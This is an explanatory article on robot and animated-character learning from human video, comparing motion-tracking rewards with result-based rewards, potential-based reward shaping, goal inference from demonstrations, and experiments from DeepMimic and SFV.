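# Copying the Motion or Rewarding the Result: A Tradeoff in Learning from Video

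## What a video shows, and what a learner can copy from it

Learning from video is a family of methods in robotics and computer animation in which a machine acquires a skill from recordings of a person performing it. The learner may be a physical robot or a simulated character, a jointed figure that moves inside a physics program. Much of the interest in these methods comes from how much easier it is to record people than to collect experience on robots. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that robot experience requires machines, remote operators and a fresh set-up of the scene for every run, while people wearing cameras can record everyday tasks with no robot present. But a person's performance also includes a path, a pace, a grip and some accidents, and whoever trains the learner has to decide how much of that it should reproduce.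 The options range from copying the person's motion as exactly as the learner's body allows to rewarding only the same result, however the learner achieves it.

### What the images contain and what they lack

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists motion, contact, changes in objects and the order of events as information that video has and still pictures lack. This information is hard to extract because software has to estimate three-dimensional positions from flat images. Wang and colleagues name hidden hands, ambiguous depth and the camera's own movement as sources of error.

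Most obviously, a video of a person lacks actions, the commands a controller sends to a robot's joints many times a second to make it move. If an operator steers a robot by remote control, the log contains those commands, and a neural network can learn to predict them from the camera images.

A video also shows fingers around an object but not how hard they squeeze it. Wang and colleagues note that a robot can follow a feasible path and still let the object slip, because the footage doesn't show friction or force.

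A demonstration can also show why someone moved as they did. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a light panel with her forehead. *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, by Lopes, Melo and colleagues, reports that 69% of the infants used their own foreheads when the adult's hands had been free, and 21% did so when she had needed her hands to hold a blanket around herself. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (2016) sets out the usual interpretation, that the infants copied the odd movement when they could see no outside reason for it and dropped it when they could. A machine that receives only the path of the adult's head gets the same data whether or not her hands were free.

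The person and the learner also have different bodies. A learner's embodiment is its shape, joints, strength and possible actions. *ImMimic* (2025), which describes a method for transferring skills from human video to robots, attributes the mismatch in actions to differences in joint limits, dynamics, size and strategy. The standard fix is retargeting, which converts a human pose into the nearest pose the robot's body can take. Because retargeting works on geometry, it can place a gripper correctly around a cup without ensuring that the grip will hold.

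*Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026; a VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns images and instructions into robot commands) uses the term "correspondence problem" for the difficulty of turning a change observed in a video into a usable signal for a particular robot. One answer is to build a reward, a number that a program computes from what the learner has just done, with higher numbers for better behavior. The program scores each attempt, meaning one complete run at the task. Over many attempts, training adjusts the learner's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that picks its next action, to favor actions that score well. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It doesn't require the demonstrator's commands or forces, because the video helps define what counts as good and the learner finds the commands itself. Finding them takes many bad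 attempts, which are a much bigger problem on a physical robot than in a simulator.

Reward-building is only one route, and probably not the most common one in current work on robot manipulation. Wang and colleagues divide the field into four approaches:

- converting human motion into robot-format demonstrations
- extracting explicit signals, among them rewards
- training image-recognition features on human video
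- learning action-like codes from the changes between frames

*From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), another survey, also names four routes, none of them centred on reward. These alternatives have to solve the correspondence problem as well. *Physical AI* points out that codes and motion tracks taken from video still need data that ties them to a robot's real actions. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) argues for rewards, on the grounds that a learned reward narrows the gap between bodies and avoids tracking hands or objects, which can work poorly when a task involves a lot of contact. That is an argument for the paper's own method, and many rewards do track hands or objects. Still, rewards have an advantage for studying copying, because a designer who writes one has to decide which features of the performance count.

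### A cup carried to a table

A person carries a full cup from a kitchen counter to a table, keeping it upright all the way. She also walks around the far side of a chair that is not in her way and raises her little finger.

The result is the cup standing on the table. The manner is how she got it there, including her path, speed, grip, posture and order of steps. Keeping the cup upright is the one part of the manner that matters to the user, because the cup is full. The detour and the little finger are quirks, meaning features the demonstrator did not intend and the user does not want the learner to copy.

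This sorting requires knowledge of the task that the video alone doesn't provide. Someone training an actor to play a duchess, for example, might want the finger copied. Even the intended result can be unclear. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, give the example of someone placing a kettle on a table. Psychologists scoring children's copying would usually accept any spot on the table, but in some settings the kettle must stand in one exact place and face a particular way, so the same footage can demonstrate two different tasks.

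### Five rewards, from closest copying to none

The table shows which features of the cup performance earn reward at five points along the range. "Yes" means a learner loses reward if it leaves the feature out.

| What the reward scores | Cup reaches table | Cup stays upright | Detour | Little finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking of the whole body | indirectly | indirectly | yes | yes |
| General style of movement | no | partly | mostly no | yes |
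| Path of the object | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Progress towards the goal | yes | seldom | depends on the measure | mostly no |
| Completion alone | yes | no | no | no |

**Tracking the whole body.** A tracking reward (some papers call it the imitation reward) compares the learner's pose with the demonstrator's retargeted pose at each moment and rises as the two get closer. The learner goes around the chair because the reference body does so at the same point in the motion. It also raises its finger, if it has one and the reconstruction includes fingers. The reward does less to ensure that the learner carries the cup. If it scores only joints, a learner that walks the route with perfect posture and an empty hand gets nearly full marks. A wrist that is a few degrees off lowers the reward only slightly, but may spill a lot of water. Tracking does provide guidance at every moment, so even a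 poor early attempt gets a score that can improve.

A learner that matches only the general style of the recordings does not have to be in a given pose at a given time. A common method is to train a second network to tell short stretches of the learner's motion from short stretches of the recordings, and to reward the learner when the network cannot tell them apart. Because each stretch lasts only a moment, the comparison barely reflects the route across the room, and the learner mostly does not copy the detour. It still copies the raised finger, which appears in many of the stretches. It also copies the level forearm, which helps keep the cup upright but does not guarantee it. Rewarding style alone gives the learner no reason to take the cup anywhere, so designers add a reward for the task.

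**Following the object trajectory.** The object trajectory is the sequence of positions and orientations of the handled object, without the hand that moves it. A reward for following it depends only on the cup's motion, so the robot doesn't have to copy the person's finger. It still has to keep the cup upright, because orientation is part of the trajectory, and take the detour, because the cup went around the chair too. A robot with two fingers can earn this reward as well as a robot with five, provided that it can move the cup along the demonstrated path. Wang and colleagues note that a target for the object doesn't determine how the robot should produce the motion. The learner has to discover a grip for itself, and the designer has to have tracked the object accurately in the video.

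**Rewarding progress towards the goal.** Two common measures of progress treat the detour differently. A goal-distance reward rises as the current image or state gets closer to the final one. If distance is measured across the floor, every step away from the table lowers the reward, which encourages the learner to skip the detour. A progress estimate comes from a model that learns to judge from images how far along a task is, often by training on the order or timing of video frames. In that case, frames from late in the detour count as further along than frames from its beginning, so a model trained on this one video would reward walking around the chair. The chair should affect the reward much less if the model learned from hundreds of people who took different routes.

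Neither measure does much to ensure that the cup is held upright. The last image shows the cup standing on a table but not how it got there. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robot manipulation, argues more generally that goal images can constrain behaviour too tightly and can also omit what matters when a task involves more than reaching an end state. A learned progress estimate might drop when the cup tips, if tipped cups look unlike anything in its training videos, but this can't be relied on. Wang and colleagues add that elapsed time and visual similarity can both fail to match real progress, since a pause takes time without advancing the task and recovering from a mistake may mean undoing earlier steps. A policy trained on a faulty estimate may learn to get high scores without finishing the task.

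**Rewarding completion alone.** A task reward depends only on whether, or how nearly, the task is done. The simplest version gives a reward once, when the cup stands on the table. The video then contributes almost nothing beyond showing what the finished task looks like. The learner no longer has a reason to copy either quirk, but it also has no reason to keep the water in the cup. If it tips out half the water to lighten the load, it still gets the full reward. The designer can add a check of the water level, which makes part of the desired manner part of the result, but a tilt that happens to spill nothing would still go unpenalized. The simplest reward also gives the learner very little guidance, because every attempt scores zero until one succeeds by luck, and a near miss scores the same as an attempt in which the robot never left the counter.

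The order of the five is only approximate, because looser copying does not remove quirks in a fixed sequence. Style matching tends to lose the detour and keep the finger, while following the object tends to do the reverse.

### Imitation, emulation and mixtures of the two

Psychologists draw a similar line for children and apes. In imitation the observer copies the form of an act, while in emulation it learns what result is possible and gets there by its own means. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested which of the two an observer uses when it can see how a device works. A demonstrator pushed a stick into the top of a puzzle box, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to fetch a prize. Twelve young chimpanzees and sixteen children aged three and four watched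 this with an opaque box, which hid the barrier, and with a clear one. Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box put a median of 59% of their stick insertions into the useless top hole, and 6% when they moved on to the clear box. Those that began with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they moved on to the opaque one. With the clear box, the chimpanzees still tended to open the door by the method they had watched, at medians of 63% and 73%. The children put medians of 71% to 80% of their insertions into the top hole with either box, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room. Researchers now call the copying of visibly useless steps over-imitation. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, in *'Over-imitation'*, reviewed 54 studies of it and concluded that it varies with the task and the setting.

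A machine that learns from video is in roughly the same position as the chimpanzee with the opaque box, because the footage alone seldom shows which steps caused the result. The machine can find out by trial and error, but only if the reward doesn't penalize it for skipping a step.

Most practical designs combine rewards from different points on the range, typically as a weighted sum. Lopes and colleagues modelled social learning in much the same way. Their simulated observer scores each possible action for low effort, for reaching the demonstration's final state, and for fit with the demonstrator's most probable goal, which may include performing an action for its own sake. It then uses a weighted sum of these scores to choose an action. They tested the model on an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in which infants watched an adult move a toy mouse across a table with a distinctive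 hop or slide. The infants copied the hop or slide much more often when the mouse ended up at a bare spot than when it ended up in a toy house. The model reproduced that difference except when the weight on the final state was close to zero. This shows that one mechanism with adjustable weights could produce both behaviours, but it is weak evidence that infants have such a mechanism. Lopes and colleagues offer no method for choosing the weights.

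When a reward has several terms, researchers can't tell from a successful policy alone which ones mattered. To find out, they run an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of the method, train again with the rest unchanged, and compare the results. For the cup, they could remove the tracking term from a reward that also has a term for completion, then check whether the cup still arrives and how much water is left in it.

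## What each kind of reward can tell apart: a formal comparison

An ablation shows what a reward term did in one experiment, but some questions about rewards can be answered from the formula alone. One is which performances each kind of reward scores as equal. This matters because if two ways of carrying the cup earn the same total reward over an attempt, training gives the learner no reason to prefer the one the user wants.

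### Four formulas and their ties

A tracking reward typically has this form at each moment:

exp(−k · error²)

The error is the gap between the learner's pose and the demonstrator's at that moment, and k sets how fast the reward falls as the gap grows. A perfect match scores 1 and a very bad one scores close to 0. The reward depends only on the size of the error, so a wrist that tips the cup five degrees too far forward scores the same as one that tips it five degrees too far back, even if only one of them spills. Anything the error doesn't measure has no effect on the reward, including the cup itself if the error covers only joints. Timing matters, because a motion that is perfect except for running half a second late has an error at nearly every moment.

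Large harmless deviations can also reduce the reward far more than small harmful ones. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to reproduce recorded and hand-animated motion clips. One part of its tracking reward is exp(−2 × the sum of the squared joint errors), with angles in radians. If that formula were applied to the cup, a 10-degree error in the wrist alone would score 0.94, even though it spills the water. Leaving a single finger joint 60 degrees below the demonstrator's raised one would score 0.11, even though this is harmless.

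A completion reward of 1 or 0 can't distinguish one success from another or one failure from another. Designers often add partial credit. In one DeepMimic task, the character has to strike a target, and the task reward is 1 once it has hit and exp(−4 × distance²) before that, so a near miss scores higher than a wide one.

A goal-distance reward is usually written

−‖φ(s) − g‖²

Here s is the current state or camera image, φ is a function that turns it into a list of numbers, and g is the corresponding list for the finished task. The bars stand for the distance between the two lists. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) computes g by averaging φ over the last frames of all the demonstration videos, and trains φ, a network, on videos of differently shaped agents doing the same task. The reward doesn't compare the learner's path with a reference path, so the learner can take more or fewer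 steps than the demonstrator did. Two states get the same reward if they are equally far from g, which includes states that differ only in something φ leaves out. For example, if φ encodes where the cup is but not how it is tilted, the reward cannot favor a level cup.

The mixed reward is a weighted sum:

w · I + (1 − w) · G

DeepMimic combines its two rewards as a weighted sum, wI + (1 − w)G, where I is the score for imitation, G is the score for the result, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Two attempts tie when the weighted loss in one score offsets the weighted gain in the other. At w = 0.5, for example, an attempt that scores 0.1 lower on imitation and 0.1 higher on the result gets the same total.

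### What the weight can and cannot change

Here are three ways a robot might respond to the cup video if a worktop joined the counter to the table. In the exact copy, the robot reproduces the person's motion almost perfectly but drops the cup near the counter. In the adapted carry, it changes its grip and route to suit its body and delivers the cup with most of the water. In the third attempt, it shoves the cup along the worktop. The scores below are invented, and the last three columns give the weighted sum.

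| Attempt | I | G | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Adapted carry | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Sliding the cup | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

The adapted carry beats the exact copy when 0.80w + 0.75(1 − w) is greater than 0.95w + 0.05(1 − w), which means w must be below 0.82. It beats sliding when w is above 0.22. The designer can therefore choose any weight between 0.22 and 0.82, but the range is this wide only if the adapted carry scores reasonably well on both counts. If it scored 0.50 on each, no weight would make it the winner. At w = 0.5, it would tie with the exact copy and lose to sliding.

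The actual balance between the two scores also depends on how often each is given. DeepMimic's policy picks an action 30 times a second, so a ten-second attempt has 300 steps. If tracking adds up to 1 at every step and completion adds 1 once, then with equal weights (w = 0.5), a 1% improvement in tracking adds three times as much reward as finishing the task, and training would be close to pure copying.

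In general, no choice of w can preserve the upright cup while removing the raised finger, because both features belong to the demonstrated motion and w scales all of I by the same factor. Suppose two adapted carries have the same G and differ only in the raised finger, which adds 0.05 to I. The carry with the raised finger then gets 0.05w more total reward. Setting w = 0 removes this difference, but it also removes any imitation reward for keeping the cup upright.

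The exception is when a quirk gets in the way of the result. Suppose that keeping the cup upright adds 0.30 to I but slows the robot and takes 0.05 off G, while the raised finger adds 0.05 to I but weakens the grip and takes 0.03 off G. The learner gains by keeping the cup upright if w is above about 0.14 and by lowering its finger if w is below about 0.38, so between those values it does what the user wants. The detour around the chair takes time, so it can also drop out as w falls, as long as G includes a penalty for taking longer. But this works only because the quirk lowers G by a lot relative to what it adds to I, and a quirk that doesn't lower G at all survives at every weight above zero.

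The more dependable remedy is to change what I compares. The designer could leave out the fingers and score the tilt of the cup directly, or weight the two features separately. Either change requires the designer to know that the tilt matters and the fingers don't, and the designer can't learn that from the weighted sum.

### Rewarding the goal also rewards haste

A reward for being close to the goal at every step favors speed, even though it doesn't depend on the demonstrator's path. For example, a robot's squared distance from the goal at five successive moments might be 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 on a direct route and 1, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 on a careful one, where it steadies the cup before setting off and slows down near the table. Both routes end with the cup in place. But if the reward penalizes squared distance, the total penalty is 1.5 for the direct route and 2.75 for the careful one, so the learner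 has a reason to hurry. If the user wants the careful carry, some other part of the reward has to favor it by at least 1.25.

The alternative is to reward the change in distance at each step. The rewards are then 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 for the direct route and 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for the careful route. Both add up to 1 because the overall change in distance is the same.

This holds only when early and late rewards count equally. Most reinforcement learning uses a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1, and multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. With discounting, even a reward given only for completion favors finishing sooner. If γ = 0.99, a completion reward of 1 is worth 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. The table gives the totals for the two routes with a much stronger discount, so that the effect is visible over a few steps.

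| What each step pays | Direct route | Careful route |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance, no discount | −1.5 | −2.75 |
| Old distance minus new distance, no discount | 1 | 1 |
| Old distance minus new distance, γ = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Old distance minus γ × new distance, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the new distance by γ restores the tie. This small correction turns out to be part of a general theorem.

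### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise get very little feedback. The learner may then pursue the extra rewards instead of the task. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its destination. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forwards earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forwards and back then earns 1 point each time, so repeating this forever earns more than arriving. Klassen also quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

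Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to a new state s′ adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table above, the potential is minus the distance. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this quantity never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer picks. Any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the task.

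The proof is that the extra reward lowers the best total a learner can still earn after taking an action in state s by exactly Φ(s). This reduction is the same for every action available in s, so the best action doesn't change. In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step forwards, a step back loses 4 points, and going back and forth loses 2 points, just as it did without the extra reward.

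The theorem holds only under conditions that designers can break without noticing. The potential must depend only on the state. A potential based on tracking error also depends on how far through the clip the learner should be, so the state must include a clock, as DeepMimic's does. The γ in the formula must equal the learner's discount factor. Without discounting, the task must be certain to end whatever the learner does, in a state whose potential is zero.

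The potential at the end matters with a discount too. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over an attempt that stops after N steps. Every potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The learner can affect the last state but not the first. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The learner prefers the ending with no reward for any γ above about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by counting the potential as zero wherever an attempt stops, including when it runs out of time.

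If changes in progress are the *only* reward and there is no discount, the same sum depends only on where the attempt starts and ends, so the reward is a graded score for the result. If the designer also sets the final potential to zero, as Grześ recommends, every attempt from the same starting point earns the same total. The learner then has no reason to prefer one attempt over another, which is why potential-based shaping needs a task reward as well.

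For learning from video, the theorem means that the form of the reward determines whether a demonstration serves as a hint or as part of the objective. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) contrasts a tracking reward for the current match at every step with one for improvement in the match. Rewarding the current match generally changes which behavior is best, which is what a designer wants if the manner of doing the task matters. Rewarding improvement, under the conditions above, does not change which behavior is best. It can help the learner find the table sooner, but it adds no lasting incentive to keep the cup upright or to raise a finger.

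Wiewiora (2003) made the idea of a hint precise in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by proving that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates throughout training as a learner without them whose initial estimates of future reward already include the potential. The demonstration works like a first guess, which experience can overrule. This also suggests a limit to the guarantee, which concerns the best policies and does not cover which policy the learner ends up with. When many ways of finishing are equally good, the first guess may well influence which one the learner settles on, so some of the demonstrator's manner could survive by chance.

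### Separating quirks from wanted manner

All of these formulas leave the designer to decide which features of the performance to score, and the video may not settle that choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several different reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. For example, if a person always carries cups upright with her little finger raised, her videos fit both a reward for the upright cup alone and a reward for the upright cup and raised finger together, and more videos of her doing the same thing wouldn't distinguish between them.

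Filming more people might show which parts of a demonstration the task requires. If ten people carry the cup by different routes with different grips, and all ten keep it upright, then keeping it upright is probably required and the routes and grips probably aren't. *K-VIL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea by tracking many points on the objects in each video and comparing each point's position, relative to another object, at the same stage of every demonstration. A point that is always in the same place becomes a fixed target. If its position varies along a line, plane, curve or curved surface, the robot may place it anywhere on that shape. For pouring, the kettle's spout gets a fixed target above the rim of the cup, and the bottom of the kettle can lie anywhere on a curve that sets the tilt.

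The number of videos limits what the method can infer. It considers a line only when there are more than two demonstrations, since any two points lie on a line, and a plane only when there are more than three. It requires more than ten for curves and curved surfaces. A single video shows no variation, so Gao and colleagues instead use a rule of thumb that fixes three points on the object, which sets its full position and orientation. K-VIL has the robot follow movement patterns fitted to the videos and doesn't use a reward, but a designer could use the same comparison to choose what a tracking reward should include.

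The inference about which parts of a motion are essential is limited by how much the demonstrators vary. Ten videos of someone who always raises her finger make the raised finger look essential. Using the right hand will also look essential if every demonstrator is right-handed, no matter how many there are.

Another way to infer intentions from a single video is to assume that people don't waste effort. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes a person who moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. She may have wanted the crackers in storage, or the box may just have been in the bowl's way. The final scene and the list of actions are the same in both cases.

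Their method, a form of inverse planning, scores each explanation by how much effort the person would have wasted if it were true:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−[cost of the observed path + cheapest cost from its end to the goal − cheapest cost from its start to the goal])

The method multiplies this by how likely the goal was beforehand and picks the more probable explanation. A tracker supplies the box's observed path, and a search program estimates the shortest paths. For the explanation that the box was in the way, the program looks for the shortest move that takes the box out of the space the bowl later passes through.

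As an example with invented numbers, suppose that moving the box into storage takes at least 2 units of effort and moving it out of the bowl's path takes at least 3. The person uses 3 units, and the box ends up both in storage and out of the way. If she wanted it in storage, she wasted 1 unit, which scores exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. If she wanted it out of the way, she wasted nothing, which scores 1, so the method treats storage as incidental. Now suppose that clearing the path takes at least 1 unit, storage takes at least 4, and she uses 4. Clearing the path then scores exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 and storage scores 1, so the method adds storage to the goal.

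When the box ends up satisfying both explanations, no effort remains under either, and the effort of the observed path is the same for both and cancels. With equal prior odds, the method then picks whichever result was harder to reach from the starting position, and the route the person's hand took makes no difference. The method therefore uses the motion less than the paper's claim that object trajectories express intent would suggest, although where the box starts and ends is still informative. The method also has to choose one explanation, even though a person may well put the crackers away both because they belong in storage and because they are in the way.

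Huang and colleagues tested the method on 96 videos from a mock-up kitchen, with four demonstrations of each of 24 cooking tasks. In every task an object blocked one of the steps, and in half of the tasks the goal also included moving that object to a new place. They counted a success only if the inferred goal exactly matched the true one.

| Method | Exact goal recovered | Accuracy on the blocking object (F1) |
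|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the final frame | 0% | 0.53 |
| Recurrent neural network | 17% | 0.47 |
| Every result achieved along the way | 24% | 0.57 |
| Graphical model of actions and goals | 26% | 0.54 |
| Inverse planning without the "in the way" explanation | 29% | 0.35 |
| Full method | 47% | 0.76 |

F1 combines two rates, the share of inferred goals that are correct and the share of true goals that the method finds. The ablation is the most useful comparison here because it suggests that the gain comes from having a second explanation for the moved object. Reasoning about wasted effort alone did worse on the blocking object than listing every result. The two learned methods had fewer than 50 training videos, so their low scores are weak evidence of how they would do with more data. The full method still got the goal wrong more than half the time, even though the kitchen was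 small, the list of possible goals was known, and the researchers had excluded videos in which the tracker lost the objects for long stretches. In a demonstration on a physical robot, the system inferred from one video that the goal was to cook the spam. The robot cooked it in a real kitchen and left the sugar box alone, since it wasn't in the way there.

The argument assumes that the demonstrator is cooperative, meaning that she is trying to make her goal clear. Carrying a box farther than necessary is a signal if she is, but it may be a habit if she is just making dinner. For the cup, suppose that the list of possible goals included "passes behind the chair". Inverse planning would tend to classify the detour as intended, because it takes more work than the direct route and nothing in the room explains it. The 14-month-olds who used their foreheads on the light panel apparently made the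 same kind of inference, which is reasonable when an adult is teaching but unreliable when she is only being filmed. Raising a finger takes so little effort that the method would have almost no evidence about whether it was intended.

Motion Reasoning also outputs only a list of results, such as cooked spam. It separates intended results from incidental ones, and it discards how the demonstrator moved, along with any quirks. It also wouldn't record that the cup stayed upright, unless someone had put "cup still full" on the list.

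The remaining option is to get the information from outside the video, by having people rate the learner's own attempts or say what matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach with a robot arm that delivers a coffee mug. The user might care about the mug's orientation or its distance from the table, the laptop, the person or the person's face. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then penalizes the learned reward if it changes when an irrelevant number changes. An earlier method, which fed the instruction to the reward model without marking anything, needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. The demonstrations were recorded arm movements with known object positions, so nothing had to be extracted from video.

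Instructions can also be ambiguous. When the instruction was only "Stay away" or "Table", Hwang and colleagues used a language model to infer what the user meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. The right instruction was among the model's guesses 76% of the time. This method again treats a departure from the shortest path as meaningful, but here the user has said something about what to look for. Even with clear instructions, about one in five of the numbers the model marked as relevant was irrelevant.

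## Simulated characters trained with and without a motion to copy

The formulas show which attempts earn equal reward, but only training shows which of those attempts a learner settles on. The clearest comparison comes from DeepMimic, where Peng and colleagues trained a simulated character on the same tasks with tracking and task rewards together, and with each alone.

### The reward in DeepMimic

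The main character is a humanoid 1.62 metres tall with a mass of 45 kilograms. Its policy sets a target angle for every joint, and simulated motors turn the joints towards those targets. Peng and colleagues took the reference motions from public collections of motion capture, which records performers' movements with specialized equipment, rather than from video. These clips last about half a second to five seconds. For a dinosaur and a dragon, they used keyframes, which are poses an animator sets by hand.

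At every step, the tracking reward scores the match in four respects and adds up the weighted scores.

| What the term compares | Weight | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.65 | exp(−2 × squared errors) | one joint 20° off: 0.78 |
| Speeds at which the joints turn | 0.10 | exp(−0.1 × squared errors) | one joint 1 radian per second off: 0.90 |
| Positions of hands and feet | 0.15 | exp(−40 × squared errors) | one hand 10 cm off: 0.67 |
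| Position of the centre of mass | 0.10 | exp(−10 × squared error) | 10 cm off: 0.90 |

With one hand 30 centimetres out of place, the score for hands and feet drops to 0.03, so moving the hand farther barely lowers it. When the character has a task, its reward is 0.7 times the tracking score plus 0.3 times the task score. Losing the whole hands-and-feet term lowers the reward by about 0.1 per step, while a character that has hit its target receives 0.3 per step for the task. Reaching in a new direction also changes the joint angles, which lowers the reward further, but a short departure from the recording can still raise the total reward.

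### Starting in mid-air and stopping after a fall

Besides shaping the reward, the recording determines how each attempt starts. The character begins at a random moment in the clip, in the performer's pose and moving at the performer's speed. A character that always starts from standing has trouble learning a backflip, because jumping lowers its reward until it learns to land, which it can only practise by jumping. If some attempts begin upside down in mid-air, it can learn the landing before the jump.

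Peng and colleagues also end an attempt as soon as the character's torso or head touches the ground, and the character earns no reward for the remaining steps. They removed each of these two features in turn. The scores below are shares of the maximum possible tracking reward.

| Skill | Both features | Always starts from the same pose | No stop after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
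| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Spinning kick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Stopping after a fall mattered a lot for the acrobatic skills, because otherwise the character could easily collect some reward by falling over and miming the motion on the ground.

The character that scored 0.73 on the backflip never learned to flip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, yet its score was 92% of that of the character with both features, presumably because much of the clip can be matched without turning over. So even when copying is the only objective, a character can get a high tracking score without learning the movement that defines the skill.

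### Kicking a target and throwing a ball

In the first of the two task experiments, the character had a recording of a spinning kick and had to hit a target with its foot. The target appeared 0.6 to 0.8 metres away, at a random height and in a random direction. In the second, the character had a recording of a baseball pitch and had to hit a target 2.5 to 3.5 metres away with a ball. The simulator held the ball in the character's hand and released it at a fixed moment. Peng and colleagues ran each trained policy 100 times.

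| Rewards during training | Kick: targets hit | Throw: targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and task | 99% | 75% |
| Tracking alone | 19% | 5% |
| Task alone | 55% | 93% |

The characters trained on tracking alone got no reward for hitting a target, so they probably hit only those targets that happened to lie where the recorded motion sent the foot or the ball.

The task-only character in the throwing experiment had the highest success rate, but it ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it. The task reward depended only on how close the ball came to the target, and running is probably the easier way to bring it close, because the character can correct its course as it runs but can't control the ball after releasing it. The reward formula also does very little to guide a beginner who throws. A ball that misses by a metre earns a task score of 0.02, and one that misses by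 half a metre earns 0.37.

For the kick, the recording made success more likely. The target was 0.8 to 1.25 metres off the ground, and a character that copies a high kick has its foot at about the right height. Without the recording, it has to learn how to lift its foot that high without falling. Copying therefore seems to help when the demonstrated motion is a good way to earn the task reward, and to hinder when an easier motion would also earn it.

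Whether 93% is better than 75% depends on what the user wants. Running is a sensible way to deliver a ball, and the recording would have ruled it out, but hits made that way are useless for animating a baseball pitcher. The experiment doesn't show that a character needs a recording to throw, however. A designer could have subtracted reward for stepping over a line, for example, which would have made part of how the character moves a requirement of the task. The recording made it possible to get a natural-looking throw without having to think of such rules.

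The numbers call for caution because Peng and colleagues took most of their figures from a single training run per policy, as each run took days. The 100 trials make it unlikely that the 18-point gap came from lucky target positions, but they don't measure how much a second training run would differ. The paper reports consistent behavior across repeated runs, with statistics from three runs for the backflip and for running. The switch from throwing to running is better evidence than the exact size of the gap.

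Peng and colleagues trained the task-only characters "without a reference motion". If those characters also lost the starting poses taken from the recording, the comparison changed two things at once, and the loss of those poses may explain some of the difference between 99% and 55%.

Tracking with a task reward was fairly flexible in other experiments. One character learned to follow a winding beam about 40 centimetres wide from a recording of someone walking straight ahead. Another learned to land from a 2-metre ledge from a recording of a landing on flat ground. A simulated Atlas robot learned to climb stairs from a recording of walking on flat ground, but its gait was awkward, and Peng and colleagues suspect the recording was part of the reason.

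### Tracking poses estimated from online video

Motion capture needs equipment and a willing performer. In *SFV*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) replaced it with YouTube clips, each showing one person performing a skill once in front of a mostly stationary camera. The reference motion comes from these clips, but the reward has the same four terms and weights as in DeepMimic.

One network estimates where each joint appears in the image, and another estimates the three-dimensional pose. Both failed at first on people who were upside down, because most training photographs show people upright, so the researchers retrained them on rotated copies of the photographs. Both networks also work on one frame at a time, so the estimated body can jump between frames. An optimization step then searches for a single smooth motion that fits both sets of estimates. This step raised the score for a front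 flip from 0.40 to 0.71.

But that score measures how well the character matches the reconstructed motion, not the person in the video. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a smoother reference may simply be easier to follow. The same problem affects comparisons between papers. The front flip scored 0.71 in SFV and 0.49 in DeepMimic, which had motion capture, but the two characters were copying different references, so we can't conclude that video produced the better flip.

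Errors in the estimates also make the starting poses worse. A jittery reference can start the character with its joints turning at unrealistic speeds. SFV therefore trains a second learner to adjust the starting poses so that the character performs well from them. For one backflip, the average score over three runs was 0.09 with a fixed start, 0.60 with starts taken directly from the reference, and 0.74 with learned starts.

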